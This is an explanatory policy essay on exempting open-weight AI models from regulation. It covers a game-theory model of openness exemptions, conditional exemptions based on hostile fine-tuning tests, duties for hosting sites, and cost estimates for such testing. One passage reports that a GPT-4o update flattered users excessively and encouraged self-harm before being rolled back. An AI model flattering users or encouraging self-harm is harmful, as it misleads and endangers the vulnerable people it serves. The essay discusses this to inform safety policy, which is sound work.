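A law that exempts open models also has to define openness, and developers may change their plans to fit the definition. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this with game theory. In the game, one company makes a general model and chooses how open it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company adapts the model for a particular use and shares the revenue with the first. Adapting the model costs less when it is more open. A regulator sets the level of openness that earns an exemption. Below that level, the first company pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the regulatory duties.

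Opening the model brings the first company a better reputation and lower hosting costs, but it gives up licence fees and has to pay for documentation and release. Qiu and colleagues find that the company keeps its model closed whenever the penalty is smaller than:

θ × (δ × a₁ + a₀ − ε × a₁ − c × a₁)

Here θ is the openness the law requires, and δ is the company's share of the revenue from a closed model. The model's performance is a₀ before the second company adapts it and a₁ afterwards. ε is the gain in reputation, and c is the cost of running the model. The more openness the law requires, the larger the penalty must be to make complying worthwhile.

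For example, if the unadapted model brings in $100 million, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05, then under their equations a closed model earns the first company $45 million before any penalty. If the law requires an openness of only 0.2, complying earns the company about $20 million, so it will open the model if the duties on a closed one would cost more than about $25 million. If the law requires 0.5, complying loses it about $18 million, so it would keep the model closed and pay, or withdraw it if the duties cost more than $45 million.

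Qiu and colleagues call it a deadweight loss when a developer pays the penalty without opening its model, since both the developer and the company adapting the model (the adapter) are worse off and nobody gets a more open model. For weak models, some combinations of penalty and required openness leave both companies better off, because the adapter improves the model a lot. For strong models, regulation can at most move money from the developer to adapters.

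The results suggest that the EU's exemption has little effect on the largest developers. It spares them from preparing some documents and appointing a representative, which costs far less than the revenue from a strong closed model. If the EU also required them to release training data and code, many developers would probably give up the exemption instead.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out competition between developers and the safety risks of stronger AI models, and treat openness as generally good. Their model therefore counts it as a success when heavier duties on closed developers push some of them to publish weights, even if the weights are dangerous. An exemption that depends on test results would avoid rewarding the release of dangerous weights.

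### An exemption with conditions

A conditional exemption would free a developer from heavy duties in exchange for a few steps it can take before publishing a model. The table sorts the duties by who could carry them out.

| Duty | Can an open developer do it? | Who else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and its training | Yes, before release | Hosting sites can require it |
| Test dangerous abilities after hostile fine-tuning | Yes, before release | Government or independent testers |
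| Receive reports of flaws | Yes, but it can't repair other people's copies | Hosting sites can pass on warnings |
| Check users' identities | Only during a restricted release or on its own service | Hosting sites and cloud companies |
| Monitor use | Only on its own service | Companies that run the model for customers |
| Recall the model | No | Hosting sites can stop distributing it |
| Guarantee labels on AI-generated content | No | Apps and social networks can label some of it |

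The documentation should cover what outsiders can't learn from the weights, including the total computation, the model the developer started from, the sources of its data and the results of its safety tests. It should also warn people about modifications that are likely to be dangerous, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

The capability test matters most. Testers could fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare the result with the best models and tools people can already get. Skilled outsiders may still find a method the testers missed, so the model should stay well below the danger line.

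*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to keep such tests affordable. When two evaluations are equally effective, regulators should require the less burdensome one, and researchers should record how much each evaluation costs and how much it reveals. A standard list of questions is cheaper than hostile fine-tuning, but it is less effective for an open model because it leaves out what people can do with the model after downloading it.

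A contact for reporting flaws takes little effort to set up, but it achieves less for an open model than for a closed one. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open model gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can still act on such reports before publishing the weights if it first offers the model as a service for a few weeks.

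If the tests show that a model adds serious risk, the exemption would not apply. The developer could restrict access, remove dangerous material from the training data and train again, or accept the heavy duties.

The law also has to deal with people who modify exempt models. Williams and colleagues would regulate people who modify a model only if the original is already regulated and they have knowingly weakened its safeguards or have other reason to think the risk unacceptable. They would then have to register and show that the risk is under control. This spares nearly everyone who fine-tunes a weak model. But Williams and colleagues accept that someone might improve a less advanced model enough to make it dangerous, and their rule would miss that. They also warn that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Counting changes by related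 companies as the developer's own would prevent this.

### What hosting sites could carry

Tse and colleagues want identity checks and monitoring to move from the developer to the companies that distribute and run open models. A download site such as Hugging Face can see who downloads a model, but not what they do with it on their own computers. A company that runs the model for customers can log requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

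A download site could refuse a large new model until its developer has uploaded the documents and test results. It could limit yellow-zone models to approved users and pass on warnings when someone finds a flaw. It could also label each modified copy with the model it came from. Researchers can sometimes identify the original model from the copy's weights, or from a hidden mark the developer put in them, though a determined person can defeat both methods. Tse and colleagues report that the original developer's limits on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy.

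Checking every model by hand would be impractical. Williams and colleagues cite a report that Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. Software could do most of the checking if sites examined only models above the computation line and copies derived from them. Even then, these duties would mainly hinder casual misuse.

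### What the conditions would cost

DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of hostile fine-tuning runs. If a fine-tuning run costs at most 1% of the original training, each run on a model like V3 would cost up to $56,000. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on chip time for all of V3's later training. At $10,000 to $56,000 each, ten hostile runs would cost $100,000 to $560,000. Four specialists working for two months, at an illustrative $20,000 a month each, would add $160,000. The total of $260,000 to $720,000 is 5% to 13% of V3's final training cost, and a smaller share of everything DeepSeek spent on the model.

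Filtering dangerous material from the training data is cheaper still. The method from *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $56,000 at the same scale. Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents, so a model trained on the filtered data may lack some useful knowledge.

For small developers, specialists are the main expense. A university that spends $50,000 on training a model might pay $5,000 for ten fine-tuning runs and the same $160,000 for specialists, more than three times the cost of the model. A low computation threshold would exempt it. A start-up just above the threshold, with a $1.7 million model, could pay up to $330,000, or 19% of its training budget. Government testers such as CAISI could do the work for firms of that size, or the law could let them share an evaluator.
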